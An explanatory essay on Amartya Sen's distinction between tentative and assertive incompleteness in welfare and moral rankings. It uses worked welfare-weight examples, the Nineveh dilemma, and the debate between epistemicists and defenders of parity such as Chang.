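# Assertive and tentative incompleteness in social and moral rankings

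## Incomplete rankings and ranges of welfare weights

A ranking in welfare economics or moral philosophy usually orders policies, institutions or whole states of society by how good each would be for the people who live with it. The ranking is incomplete if, for at least one pair of options, it ranks neither as at least as good as the other. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who has worked on incomplete rankings since 1970, holds that careful reasoning can properly end in one. He calls a gap in a ranking tentative if more information or reflection may close it, and assertive if the gap is itself the conclusion. The distinction matters for welfare weights, the numbers that fix how much one person's gain counts against another's, because people who set these weights can often defend only a range.

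### Ties, gaps and best options

The definitions all start from the relation "at least as good as", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) shows how to define the other relations from it. Option x is better than option y when x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. The two are equally good when each is at least as good as the other, and someone who judges them equally good is indifferent between them. If neither is at least as good as the other, the pair is unranked, which leaves a gap in the ranking.

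A gap in a ranking differs from indifference, which is itself a ranking, though the two are easy to confuse because in both cases nobody can point to the better option. Someone who finds two routes to work equally good has compared them and ranked them level. But if they cannot rank a life in medicine against a life in music, they have judged neither that the two are equally good nor that one is better.

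A ranking is complete if it leaves no gaps, so that in every pair of options one or both are at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z. A ranking with both properties can be written as a single list, with ties where needed. A relation can be transitive without being complete. For example, "is an ancestor of" orders a grandmother, mother and daughter, but does not order two cousins.

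Economists commonly assume completeness, and it is part of the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, but many choices do not require it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person choosing among five objects who knows she prefers the first to each of the others. She does not need to rank the other four.

Her first object is an optimal option, one at least as good as every available option. A weaker notion is a maximal option, one that no available option is better than. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, separates the two with an example in which x and y are both better than z but are not ranked against each other. Both x and y are maximal, because nothing is better than either. Neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option may not be optimal if the ranking is incomplete.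 In a complete ranking the two notions coincide, because an option that nothing is better than must be at least as good as everything else. This is probably why so many writers on ethics and economics overlook the difference. Sen thinks the oversight has done harm by encouraging the belief that reasoning about a choice is unfinished until it has found the best option.

### Why comparing policies takes welfare weights

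Suppose a government can adopt one of three policies and knows how much each would benefit two groups of citizens, A and B. Policy P gives group A a gain of 10 and group B a gain of 2. Policy Q gives them 4 and 8, and policy R gives them 1 and 9. Which policy is best?

The least controversial test is the Pareto criterion, on which a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It cannot rank P, Q and R, because every move between them makes one group worse off. In the move from P to Q, group A loses 6 units and group B gains 6. In the move from Q to R, A loses 3 and B gains 1. Public policy normally involves such conflicts, as *Welfare Economics*, a chapter on utilitarianism.net, illustrates with two people. Xander is better off in one outcome and Yasmin in the other, so saying which outcome is better typically requires comparing what the difference means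 to Xander with what it means to Yasmin.

Voting does not supply that comparison either. Group A ranks the policies P, Q, R, and group B ranks them R, Q, P, so the larger group wins a vote between any two of them. The votes would be the same if P gave group B 7.9 instead of 2, although B would then have almost no complaint against P. Rankings show which policies each group prefers, but not by how much. In his Nobel lecture of December 1998, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen traces much of the pessimism in the field to this loss of information. Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that no rule based on individual rankings alone can meet a short list of mild-looking conditions, one of which requires a complete social ordering. Sen reports that the impossibility goes away if the rule can also use comparisons between people, even if these show only who is better off than whom.

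A welfare weight is the simplest way to express such a comparison numerically. We multiply each group's gain by its weight before adding up the gains. Doubling every weight changes no comparison, so only the ratio between weights matters, and we can set group A's weight to 1 and call group B's weight w. If w is 2, a unit of gain to B counts as much as two units to A. A policy that brings a gain of a to group A and b to group B scores a + wb.

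British officials do this kind of sum when they appraise spending. In *The Green Book 2026* (2026), HM Treasury tells them to estimate the social value of each option, including its distributional effects, and to select the one that represents best value for money. The new edition encourages distributional weighting more strongly where it is relevant, according to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*. Distributional weights are welfare weights that officials apply to benefits going to different groups. In May 2026 Britain's Department for Transport published a study of how to use them, *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026), in which the consultancy Systra and the Institute for Transport Studies reviewed the department's own method. They also considered a complication that any such method faces, which is that benefits in one market pass through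 into others, so the people who first receive a gain may not keep it. For example, commuters may lose what they gain from a new rail line if their landlords raise the rent.

None of this gives a value for w. Many distributional weights depend partly on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives estimates of this from 1.0 to 1.5.

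### Nero and the burning of Rome

For a long time economists thought they had to choose between an exact w and no w at all. The utilitarian economists of the nineteenth century, following Jeremy Bentham, added up everyone's utility as if it came in a common unit. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others attacked this practice as unscientific. Robbins wrote that "no common denominator of feelings is possible", and most economists came to agree. From the 1940s the "new welfare economics" relied only on the Pareto criterion.

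Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that the literature had dealt only with these two extremes, full comparability and none, while people frequently make judgments that fit neither. The accompanying example is the Emperor Nero, who according to legend enjoyed watching Rome burn. Almost anyone would say that Nero's gain did not outweigh what all the other Romans lost. Yet a strict follower of Robbins cannot say this, and the Pareto criterion does not condemn the fire, because one person gained from it.

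Suppose, with invented figures, that Nero's pleasure comes to 50 units on a scale suited to him, and the other Romans' losses come to 100,000 units on a scale suited to them. The fire then lowered total welfare unless one of Nero's units is worth at least 2,000 of theirs. A person might have no idea whether the right exchange rate is one third, 5 or 40, and still be certain that it is below 2,000, which is enough to conclude that the fire lowered total welfare. Nobody has to put the emperor's and the citizens' feelings "in an exact one-to-one correspondence", as Sen puts it in the Nobel lecture. This middle position is called partial comparability.

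The example is necessarily lopsided. It proves that some comparisons hold even when the exact rate is unknown, but it doesn't show how many do in ordinary politics. Sen claims in the lecture that rather limited comparability is quite often enough for social decisions. In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, the mathematician Pivato (2010) supports this claim by listing policy questions that crude comparisons can settle, such as whether to move wealth from the very rich to the very poor, pay for disaster relief, or quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. But in each of these, as in Nero's fire, one side has an enormous stake and the other a modest one. Pivato grants that when two people live in roughly equal circumstances, it is hard to say which is happier, and precise comparison may be impossible. A dispute over two moderate tax reforms could easily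 involve comparisons like that.

### The range rule

Sen's 1970 model turns the thought about Nero into a rule. Begin with the admissible range, the set of welfare weights that nobody has managed to rule out. Then:

x ranks at least as high as y when the weighted sum of gains from x is at least as large as the weighted sum of gains from y for every weight in the admissible range.

If x scores higher at some admissible weights and y at others, the rule leaves the pair unranked. With two groups, policy x ranks at least as high as policy y if its score, a + wb, is no smaller than y's at every admissible w. Only the two ends of the range need checking, because the difference between the scores is a straight line in w, so a policy that is ahead at both ends is ahead everywhere in between.

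For more than two groups, w becomes a list of weights, one for each person or group. Pivato describes Sen's model in this general form, as a weighted utilitarian sum in which the list of weights is an unknown element of a "convex cone". This means that any positive multiple of an admissible list is also admissible, and so is the sum of any two admissible lists. Both assumptions are harmless, the first because only the ratios of the weights matter, and the second because a policy that wins under each of two lists also wins under their sum. With two groups, the cone amounts to an interval of values for w.

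The rule always yields a transitive ranking, because if x scores at least as high as y and y at least as high as z at every admissible weight, then x scores at least as high as z at every such weight. The ranking may be incomplete, however. A transitive ranking that may be incomplete is called a quasi-ordering, and Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (2017), an expanded edition of a 1970 work, has a formal chapter called "Aggregation Quasi-Orderings".

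The number of unranked pairs depends on the width of the range. If the range is a single number, every pair is ranked, as the old utilitarians wanted. If it includes every positive number, the rule becomes the Pareto criterion. A very small w makes group A's gain decisive and a very large w makes group B's decisive, so a policy passes at every weight only if it does at least as well for both groups. Sen (1970) calls the cases between these limits a continuum of intermediate assumptions.

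### Three policies and a disputed weight

Suppose, in the earlier example of the government with three policies, that its advisers can defend any value of w from 1/2 to 2 and no value outside that range. Policy P scores 10 + 2w, Q scores 4 + 8w and R scores 1 + 9w.

| Policy | Gain to A | Gain to B | Score at w = 1/2 | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 9/7 | Score at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
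| P | 10 | 2 | 11 | 12 | about 12.6 | 14 |
| Q | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 | about 14.3 | 20 |
| R | 1 | 9 | 5.5 | 10 | about 12.6 | 19 |

Q ranks above R for every w in the range. Its lead is 3 − w, which is positive whenever w is below 3, and the whole range is well below 3. The Pareto criterion cannot rank Q above R, because R is better for group B, but rough knowledge of w is enough to do so.

P's value exceeds Q's by 6 − 6w, so P is better when w is below 1 and Q is better when w is above 1. Weights both below and above 1 are admissible, so the two policies are unranked. P and R are also unranked, because their order reverses at w = 9/7. No policy is better than P or Q, so both are maximal, but R is not, because Q is better than R. No policy is optimal, so an official instructed to select the best option cannot do so.

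P and Q are unranked when w ranges from 1/2 to 2, but it would be a mistake to call them equally good. R is unranked against P, and P against Q, yet R ranks below Q. If being unranked meant being equally good, transitivity would make R exactly as good as Q. P and Q would be tied if the advisers agreed that w is exactly 1. Each would then score 12, the ranking would be complete, and both policies would be optimal.

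Finding an optimal option does not always require ranking every pair. If the advisers could rule out every weight below 1.1, Q would beat both P and R at every remaining weight. P and R would still be unranked, since 9/7 (about 1.29) lies inside the new range, but this would not affect the choice of policy.

The arithmetic does not settle whether the advisers should try to rule out more weights, because it is the same whatever the reason for the range. There may be a correct w that nobody has found. If it is 1.4, for example, Q is the better policy and the government does not know it yet. Or there may be no single correct w, because the weights from 1/2 to 2 are all equally defensible and will remain so even after everyone has learned everything there is to learn about groups A and B. In that case, P and Q will remain unranked too.

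## Sen's two kinds of incompleteness

Sen would call the advisers' gap between policies P and Q tentative if they have not finished their work, and assertive if they have concluded that P and Q cannot be ranked. He developed these terms in stages, in writings from 1992 to 2018, and the two kinds of incompleteness are easy to confuse.

### From two reasons to two kinds

In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), before he distinguished two kinds of incompleteness, Sen gave two reasons for accepting an incomplete ranking of people's well-being, or of how unequal different societies are. The fundamental reason, as he called it, lies in the subject matter. Bellanca and Biggeri (2013), in *Capabilities and Human Dilemmas*, summarise it as the ambiguities and shades of human judgments on complex alternatives. If the idea of well-being is ambiguous, a complete ranking of lives would be more precise than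 the idea it is supposed to express. The pragmatic reason is that we can use the parts of a ranking we have already sorted out without waiting to sort out the rest.

A passage from the same book, quoted by Bellanca and Biggeri, uses a range of weights, much as the 1970 model did. If a unit of x is weighted at between 1/5 and 1/2 of a unit of y, one unit of x and two of y rank above two units of x and one of y. But three units of x alone and one unit of y alone are unranked, because three units of x are worth anywhere from 0.6 to 1.5 units of y.

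Either of Sen's reasons could lead someone to leave that last pair unranked. Someone who accepts the fundamental reason thinks that x and y have no exact rate of exchange, while someone who accepts only the pragmatic reason may think that they have one but decline to wait until it is found. The pragmatic reason therefore applies whatever the source of the gap, and economists still rely on it. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, follow Sen in allowing incomplete social rankings because completeness is often too demanding for practical purposes. Their examples are global environmental policy and the response to pandemics, where people disagree about how strongly to object to inequality. The pragmatic reason applies in these cases whether or not that disagreement could ever be resolved.

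In "Maximization and the Act of Choice" (*Econometrica*, 1997), Sen distinguished tentative from assertive incompleteness. Incompleteness is tentative when some pairs are not yet ranked but may be ranked with more deliberation or information. It is assertive when someone asserts that a pair cannot be ranked. A person who calls a gap tentative is not predicting that it will close, only allowing that it may. A gap can also be tentative when nobody is missing any facts, because more deliberation may be enough to close it.

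In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen added "supplementary criteria" (further standards that people have not yet applied) to the list of things that might close a tentative gap. He also described the usual causes of such gaps as operational, meaning that people may know too little or the calculation may be too complex. Here he drew on Herbert Simon's work on "bounded rationality", the way people decide when their time and powers of calculation are limited. Operational obstacles can last a long time, and Sen thinks a working theory of justice has to make room for the gaps they leave. An assertive gap has a different place in such a theory, because "x and y cannot be ranked in terms of justice" is one of the theory's own conclusions.

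The same book describes the kind of conflict that might lead to such a conclusion. The political philosopher John Rawls gave total priority to the worst-off group, so that even its smallest gain outweighs a huge loss to people who are almost as badly off. Sen thinks that impartial observers could reasonably take quite different positions on this, and that full information would not resolve their disagreement. They could also differ over how large a reduction in economic inequality would justify a small loss of liberty. But they could agree that persistent famine is unjust, or that governments should not torture prisoners.

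In the 2016 lecture *Reason and Justice*, Sen presented reasoning as a process that takes time. A tentative ranking is what a person can assert at one stage of it, perhaps while still looking for facts or trying to resolve "contrary considerations". He also questioned an assumption common in information theory, that people know everything that follows from what they know. Such people would immediately see the answer to any mathematical puzzle, but real people can have every relevant fact and still fail to work out which option is better. Sen used the phrase "equilibriated incompleteness" for a ranking that still has gaps when the reasoning has come to rest. In *The importance of incompleteness*, Sen (2018) asked how incompleteness arises "as an essential part of rational reflections". In asking this, he no longer treated a gap mainly as something that reflection has yet to remove.

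### Ashraf and Nineveh

The lecture also contains Sen's fullest example of an assertive gap. Ashraf, a committed opponent of terrorism in present-day West Asia, learns that a terrorist group has threatened to completely destroy the historic city of Nineveh, in Iraq, without killing anyone, and to murder a thousand people elsewhere. He and his allies can prevent one of these atrocities but not both.

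The thousand people have an obvious claim on Ashraf. Nineveh may be valuable in itself, and a great many future generations would value it. Sen holds that there are good reasons for giving priority to the lives and good reasons for giving priority to the city, and that careful reflection need not eliminate either set. After finishing his reasoning, Ashraf may still be unable to say that saving Nineveh is at least as good as saving the thousand, or the reverse. He does not think the two losses are equally bad either. He can rank many other pairs of options. For example, he would let Nineveh be destroyed if the alternative were the destruction of the whole of Syria. Sen thinks that when Ashraf cannot rank two options, as with Nineveh and the thousand people, he may choose either and is not obliged to choose one over the other.

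Sen's case for thinking that Ashraf's reasoning has ended, and not just paused, begins with the logic of the relation "at least as good as". Ashraf answers no when asked whether saving Nineveh is at least as good as saving the thousand, and no again when asked the reverse. Both questions have definite answers, so on this view the comparison is finished and the pair is unrankable. A critic who finds a mistake here has to add the demand that if x is not better than y, then y must be at least as good as x. Sen asks what could justify that demand. Replying that complete rankings make decisions easier begs the question, because the usefulness of a ranking is no evidence that it exists. Ashraf can also make a reasoned choice without a complete ranking, since a maximal option is enough.

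This is a good argument that an assertive gap is possible, but a much weaker one that Nineveh is an example. Plenty of people would say at once that a thousand lives matter more than any city, and the logic of relations gives them no reason to change their minds. Sen's case against them rests on the claim that Ashraf's best reasoning puts neither option above the other. Someone who believes that every such gap is ignorance will accept this as a fact about Ashraf's reasoning but reject the conclusion about the options themselves, that neither is at least as good as the other. Sen does guard against one version of the worry, that people will declare pairs unrankable to save themselves trouble. He says that his view does not excuse anyone from trying to rank every unranked pair, and that the attempt often succeeds.

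We choose between things with no common unit of measurement all the time. A person who loves bananas and hates apples, for example, will take the banana without difficulty. Sen therefore rejects the idea that Ashraf's difficulty comes from the lack of a common unit for lives and monuments.

A painful choice is not a reliable sign of a gap either. Bellanca and Biggeri borrow a case from the philosopher Carla Bagnoli, in which a mother can pay for only one of her equally talented twin daughters to study music. The mother might find tossing a coin repugnant and look desperately for a reason to favour one of them. Bellanca and Biggeri count this as a dilemma, and it may well be one. But if the daughters' claims are equal in every respect, the two options are equally good, and the mother has no gap in her ranking because she ranks them as equal.

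### Neither values nor facts alone

The Nineveh case suggests a simple reading of Sen's distinction, in which assertive gaps come from conflicts of value and tentative gaps from missing information. Bellanca and Biggeri come close to this reading. They describe a "provisional incompleteness" that information can resolve, and illustrate it with Sen's example of a person comparing a medical intervention with a visit to a foreign country, whose judgment may vary with what she knows about her health. They argue that incompleteness proper arises when a person values things from contrasting points of view that are hard to combine into one judgment, not from gaps in information or a limited ability to process it. But they have trouble keeping to this distinction, because they then add ignorance as a second reason why incompleteness is inevitable. Their example is a diner who wants to choose the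 tastiest dish but could do so only after tasting them all.

Sen's wording does not always treat gaps in information as tentative and conflicts of values as assertive. Someone who is still thinking about a conflict of values has a tentative gap, even if she has all the facts. So does someone who has the facts and settled values but has not finished the calculation. Meanwhile, both *The Idea of Justice* and the 2016 lecture list "unbridgeable gaps in information" among the sources of lasting incompleteness, along with conflicts of judgment that nobody can resolve. Sen adds in the lecture that "unbridgeable" means unbridgeable in practice, not just unbridged so far.

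It is clearer to ask separately what causes a gap in a ranking and whether anything could close it. The answers vary independently, as the examples in the table show. All the examples except the patient and Ashraf are invented.

| Cause of the gap | Something could close it | Nothing could close it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | A patient is waiting for test results before she ranks an operation against a trip abroad | Officials compare two nuclear waste sites by how many people each will harm over 10,000 years |
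| Unfinished reasoning or calculation | A planner has all the data on two rail timetables but is still computing the delays | A chess player compares two opening moves by their results under perfect play |
| Conflict between values | A scholarship committee has not yet discussed how to weigh need against talent | Ashraf compares saving Nineveh with saving a thousand lives |

The patient, the planner and the committee all have tentative gaps, but only the patient lacks facts. The committee's gap comes entirely from a conflict between values, but it may disappear after an hour's discussion if the members find that they agree that need should decide between candidates of similar talent.

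The chess player's gap lasts for a different reason from Ashraf's. Every opening move leads to a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play perfectly from then on, so for any two moves, either they are tied or one is better. But no computer could examine all the positions in a full search of the game. Sen counts complex calculation among the causes of tentative incompleteness, and he allows that a tentative gap can be hardy. The chess player's gap is an extreme example.

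The waste sites are an example of a permanent information gap. Everyone may agree that the better site is the one that will harm fewer people, but nobody can find out which site that is, because nobody can find out where people will be living in 10,000 years. It isn't clear where such a gap belongs in Sen's scheme. *The Idea of Justice* lists unbridgeable information gaps as a cause of lasting incompleteness, but a few pages later it mentions limited knowledge as a cause of tentative incompleteness. In the lecture, Sen discusses unbridgeable information together with unresolvable judgment before turning to tentative incompleteness, which he contrasts with incompleteness "that cannot be removed". If permanence is the test, the waste sites belong in the same category as Nineveh.

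But the officials should not assert that the two sites are unrankable, because either one site will harm fewer people than the other or both will harm the same number. The officials can properly assert only that they will never know which. A permanent information gap is like Ashraf's case in that it will last, and like the patient's in that there is a fact about how the options rank, so it is best to treat it as a separate case.

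Missing information does not always prevent people from ranking their options. Sen notes that they can sometimes compare expected values, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. To do this, they need reliable probabilities and must accept the axioms behind the method. If the officials had reliable probabilities for where people will settle, they could choose the site with the lower expected number of victims. They would then have a complete ranking of the two options, even though they would never learn the actual numbers. A permanent lack of facts therefore leaves a permanent gap in the ranking only when people also lack an acceptable way to reason without those facts.

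### One list of unranked pairs, two claims

Imagine two committees that consider policies P, Q and R and publish the same results. Each ranks Q above R, and each leaves P unranked against both Q and R. One committee regards its gaps as tentative and the other regards them as assertive. To see what they disagree about, take this statement:

P is better than Q, or Q is better than P, or they are equally good.

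This may be true for the tentative committee, although its members do not know which of the three parts is true. Some of Sen's phrasing in the lecture supports this reading. He says that tentative incompleteness can come from a failure to "discern the truth" about a complex problem. And in his version of the story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it cannot tell which is better, one stack very likely was better. But the tentative committee is not committed to the truth of the statement, because it has left open the possibility that further work will show P and Q to be unrankable.

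For the assertive committee the statement is false, because each of its three parts implies that one policy is at least as good as the other, and the committee denies that either is. It has a definite answer to every question about how P and Q compare. Sen argues more generally that a person could answer every such question and still face a decision that the answers do not settle. The tentative committee has published the same list but has fewer answers.

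A list of unranked pairs cannot distinguish the committees, because it records only that neither policy is listed as at least as good as the other. That relation does not hold for the assertive committee, whereas nobody has established whether it holds for the tentative one. Ordinary descriptions of hesitation can be ambiguous in the same way. Piggins and Salles (2007) use "instances of indeterminacy" for cases where someone finds it difficult to integrate conflicting feelings into a preference or into indifference. This could describe someone who will sort out her feelings by next week or someone who never will.

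Sen's range rule can also be read in two ways. If one value of w, the weight on group B's gains, is correct, that value determines which policy is better, and the rule only identifies the comparisons that the advisers are entitled to make. If no single value is correct, the rule can be read as an account of what "at least as good as" means. On that reading, neither P nor Q is at least as good as the other, because each scores lower at some admissible weight.

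On another reading of the gap, neither committee is right. Qizilbash's *Philosophical Accounts of Vagueness, Fuzzy Poverty Measures and Multidimensionality* examines words such as "tall" and "poor", which have borderline cases. According to one account of such words, supervaluationism, a statement is "super-true" if it is true under every admissible way of making the word precise. A man of middling height is tall under some admissible definitions and not under others, so neither "he is tall" nor "he is not tall" is super-true. But "he is tall or he is not tall" is super-true, because it holds wherever one draws the line.

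Suppose that "better" is vague in this way, and that each w from 1/2 to 2 is an admissible way of making it precise. At any such w, either one policy scores higher or the two are level. The statement that divided the committees, that one policy is better or the two are equally good, is therefore true at every admissible w, which makes it super-true. But none of its three parts (the first policy is better, the second is better, they are equally good) is super-true. The advisers could then assert the whole statement while saying that no fact is hidden from them and that there is no answer as to which part is true.

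Defenders of supervaluationism count it in the theory's favour that it preserves the logical law that everyone either is or is not tall, though this may sound evasive. The theory also differs from Sen's assertive incompleteness, on which the three-part statement is false. Sen's own position developed on this point. The fundamental reason he gave in 1992 appealed to ambiguity, and would suit a theory of vagueness quite well. By 2016 he was making the stronger claim that both "at least as good" statements about an unranked pair are incorrect.

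Disagreement between people can produce a similar gap. *The Idea of Justice* points out that even if every member of a group has a complete ranking, the comparisons they all accept may form an incomplete one. Suppose one adviser is sure that w is 0.8 and another is sure that it is 1.5. At 0.8, P scores 11.6 and Q scores 10.4, so the first adviser ranks P higher. At 1.5, P scores 13 and Q scores 16, so the second ranks Q higher. Their shared ranking has a gap between P and Q, but neither adviser has asserted that the policies are unrankable. To establish an assertive gap, someone would have to argue that both weights are defensible and that no single weight is correct.

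### Assertive verdicts that remain open to revision

Sen adds in *The Idea of Justice* that a theory that asserts a gap can itself remain open to scrutiny and revision. If Ashraf might change his mind next year, his gap may seem no different from a tentative one.

Being open to revision concerns how firmly someone holds a verdict and does not change what the verdict is. A radiologist who has studied an X-ray and reported no fracture may say next week that there is one, and so may a radiologist who has not looked at it yet, but only the first will have a report to withdraw. Similarly, if a new argument convinces Ashraf that the thousand lives come first, he has to admit that his earlier verdict was wrong. If the tentative committee discovers that w is 1.4, however, it will rank Q above P without having been wrong about anything.

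A new ranking is also not always a revision. Suppose Ashraf learns that the terrorists would destroy only an outlying stretch of Nineveh's walls, and decides to save the thousand people. He is now comparing a different pair of options, so his verdict on the original pair may have been right.

In practice the distinction is less clear. Sen wants people to keep trying to rank pairs they have not managed to rank, so a conscientious person with an assertive gap may act much like a person with a tentative one. Confidence also comes in degrees. Ashraf might think it 60 per cent likely that the pair is unrankable and 40 per cent likely that he has missed something. Sen does not say how confident a person must be to be entitled to call a pair unrankable. It would be more accurate for Ashraf to report his doubt than to pick one of the two labels.

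According to the lecture, a person may know that a gap is tentative because she can say what type of information would resolve it, as the patient waiting for her test results can. But being unable to name a missing fact or argument does not show that nothing is missing, since people stuck on a hard problem often have no idea what they are missing until they find it. Ashraf cannot name anything that would settle his comparison. We should expect this if the city and the thousand lives are unrankable, but also if he has overlooked an argument.

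## Could more inquiry close every gap?

Ashraf can find no reason to rank saving Nineveh above or below saving the thousand people. Some philosophers would say that one choice is still better, or that the two are exactly equal, and that he does not know which. If they are right about every case of this kind, no two options are unrankable, and anyone who asserts a gap is mistaken. Donald Regan defended such a view in "Value, Comparability, and Choice" (1997). In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), Chang calls its supporters epistemicists because they attribute hard comparisons to a limit on what we know.

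### The argument from ignorance

The argument has three premises:

1. Whatever standard we use to compare two options, such as how good each would be as a career, either one option is better or the two are equally good.
2. People often cannot tell which of these is true, especially when the options are good in very different ways.
3. Someone who cannot tell will leave the pair unranked, just as she would if the options were unrankable.

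The conclusion is that every apparent gap comes from ignorance. The first premise alone rules out unrankable pairs. The other two explain why people would believe in such pairs even if none existed.

One defence of the first premise appeals to language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* lists Regan, and more recently Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, among philosophers who argue that our concepts or language rule out unrankable pairs. On one version, it is a truth of logic that a comparative such as "taller" or "better" can order any two things it applies to. Of any two people, one is at least as tall as the other, and "better" has the same grammar as "taller".

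But "healthier" has that grammar too, and if one man has asthma and another has a bad back, it is far from obvious that one must be at least as healthy as the other. Unlike height, which is a single quantity, health has many parts. Chang thinks some of the premise's appeal comes from treating comparisons of beauty as if they were comparisons of length. Still, epistemicists can seriously weaken the case for unrankable pairs without proving the first premise. If ignorance explains every case in which people leave a pair unranked, those cases are no evidence that unrankable pairs exist.

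Epistemicists can also disagree about how much inquiry would achieve. In *Incommensurable choices and the problem of moral ignorance*, Katz expects a bit of sustained investigation and reflection to remove most gaps. In *Parity versus Ignorance*, Schulz (2023) says the epistemicist thinks people facing hard choices are "irresolvably ignorant" of how their options compare. On that version, a hard choice is like the choice between the two nuclear waste sites, where there is a correct ranking but nobody will ever find it.

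### Two careers and a small raise

Opponents of the ignorance view usually begin with the small-improvement test. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, and the philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known example in 1986. A person must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and a successful career as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. Suppose that the law firm now adds $1,000 a year to its offer, the sum Chang uses in a similar case. The test then runs as follows:

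1. Neither the law career nor the music career is better than the other.
2. The law career with the raise is better than the law career without it.
3. The law career with the raise is not better than the music career.

If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than the law career would also be better than the music career. The law career with the raise would then be better than the music career, which contradicts the third step. So the two original careers are not equally good. By the first step, neither is better than the other, so they cannot be ranked.

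The logic is sound, but the chooser may not be entitled to the first and third steps. Suppose there is a correct ranking, which we can express as the pay rise that would make the law career exactly as good as the music career. The chooser knows only that this figure is between minus $20,000 and plus $20,000, and she thinks every amount in between equally likely. Before the raise, she gives law a 50 per cent chance of being the better career. After the $1,000 raise, law is better if the true figure is below $1,000, so its chance rises to 52.5 per cent. She knows that the raise improves the law career but still cannot say that it makes law better than music, even though one of the three ordinary relations has held between the careers all along.

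The test therefore shows that she has not judged the careers equal. It does not even show that they are unequal. The true figure might be zero, in which case the raise made law the better career and she failed to notice.

Katz makes the same point with pieces of paper. One has the outline of Texas and another the outline of Idaho, and a person looking at them cannot tell which has the larger area. A third piece is a slightly smaller Idaho. The viewer can easily see that the first Idaho is larger than the second, but neither is easy to compare with Texas. The viewer responds to the shapes exactly as the chooser does to the two careers, even though area is a complete ranking and measuring the pieces would show which is larger.

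Katz also gives an example from economics, which is closer to welfare. People could not say whether a rise in income from $10,000 to $20,000 brings more joy than a rise from $100,000 to $200,000, and they still could not say when one dollar was added to the second rise. Katz credits John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with removing the difficulty by constructing a scale of utility, which infers the size of a person's gains from her preferences among gambles. But their method assumes that those preferences are complete. If they have gaps, the method does not produce a single scale, so it cannot show that inquiry would close the gaps.

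### Coffee, tea and first-person authority

To rule out ignorance, Chang looks for a chooser who already has every relevant fact. In one example, you taste a cup of Sumatra Gold coffee, which is sharp and pungent, and a cup of Pearl Jasmine tea, which is soothing and fragrant. You judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first, but not better than the coffee. Chang thinks you have authority over such judgments, because what tastes better to you depends on your own verdict. An epistemicist would have to claim that you can drink both cups attentively and still be unable to find out which tastes better to you.

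The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that memory could be at fault when you like neither coffee nor tea better. Nobody can savour both drinks at once, so your memory of the coffee is already fading by the time you taste the tea. McMahan had experienced this with whiskeys. Chang answers this worry by changing the example to a blue dress and a red dress hanging side by side, because you can still like neither better while you are looking at both.

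Chang accepts that people can be wrong about their own tastes when a difference is too small to notice, such as one extra grain of sugar. Epistemicists can build on this concession. Schulz uses an "anti-luminosity" argument, which is meant to show that a certain kind of fact can hold without our being in a position to know it. Applied to drinks, the argument might start with a hundred cups of jasmine tea, each so slightly better than the last that you cannot tell neighbouring cups apart. The first cup tastes worse to you than the coffee and the hundredth tastes better. If you know that cup 80 tastes better than the coffee, cup 79 must taste better too, since otherwise you could easily have been wrong about cup 80. If you always knew when a cup tasted better than the coffee, you would also know it about cup 79, so cup 78 would have to taste better, and so on down to the first cup. But the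 first cup tastes worse, so you cannot always know when a cup tastes better than the coffee.

This shows that at least one cup tastes better to you than the coffee without your knowing it, but not that the same is true throughout the middle of the row. You may easily tell cup 40 from cup 60 and still rank neither against the coffee, so a failure to notice small differences cannot be the whole explanation. An epistemicist could answer that comparing across kinds is harder than comparing within a kind, as it was with Texas and Idaho. But the area of a piece of paper does not depend on how large it looks to anyone, and it is hard to think of a similarly independent fact that could make one drink taste better to you while you, fully informed and paying attention, deny that it does. Chang therefore seems to have the stronger argument about coffee and tea.

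Chang admits that the drinks example supports only a narrow conclusion. An epistemicist can concede that case and still attribute the gaps in all the comparisons people argue about to ignorance, because nobody has first-person authority over which of two careers is better or which of two income distributions is more just.

### Careful judges who find no winner

For cases without such authority, Chang imagines a philosophy department that must decide whether Aye or Bea has shown more philosophical talent in her writings so far. The committee members read everything, argue at length and collect opinions from around the world. They conclude that neither candidate has shown more talent. They do not feel uncertain, and Chang thinks their thorough work gives them positive evidence for the conclusion. The epistemicist must say that they are wrong, or at least that they have claimed more than they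 know, and explain why careful people so regularly make the same mistake.

An obvious explanation is that people who search for a winner and fail to find one conclude that there is none. Chang considers this and replies that the committee has positive evidence, not just a lack of evidence for either candidate. But a thorough search that finds no large difference in talent is good evidence only against a large difference. It is much weaker evidence against a small one, which would be enough to rank the candidates. Chang claims only that the committee has some warrant for its judgment, which is fair, but the judgment may be reasonable without being a good reason to reject the ignorance view.

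Chang also has a version of the test that does not depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. It compares two very different careers and varies the salary of the first. With enough extra money the first career becomes better than the second, and with a large enough cut it becomes worse. The test assumes that a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one, so there must be a salary between these extremes at which the first career is neither better nor worse than the second. The careers cannot be equally good at that salary either, because adding fifty cents would then make the first career better and removing fifty cents would make it worse. These two versions differ by exactly one dollar, which the assumption forbids.

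An epistemicist will reject the assumption about the dollar. If there is an exact ranking, then at some salary a single dollar makes the difference, just as a single gram can tip a pair of scales that is nearly balanced. If this sounds absurd for careers, that is mainly because no one could tell which dollar it was. The argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who already accepts the first premise.

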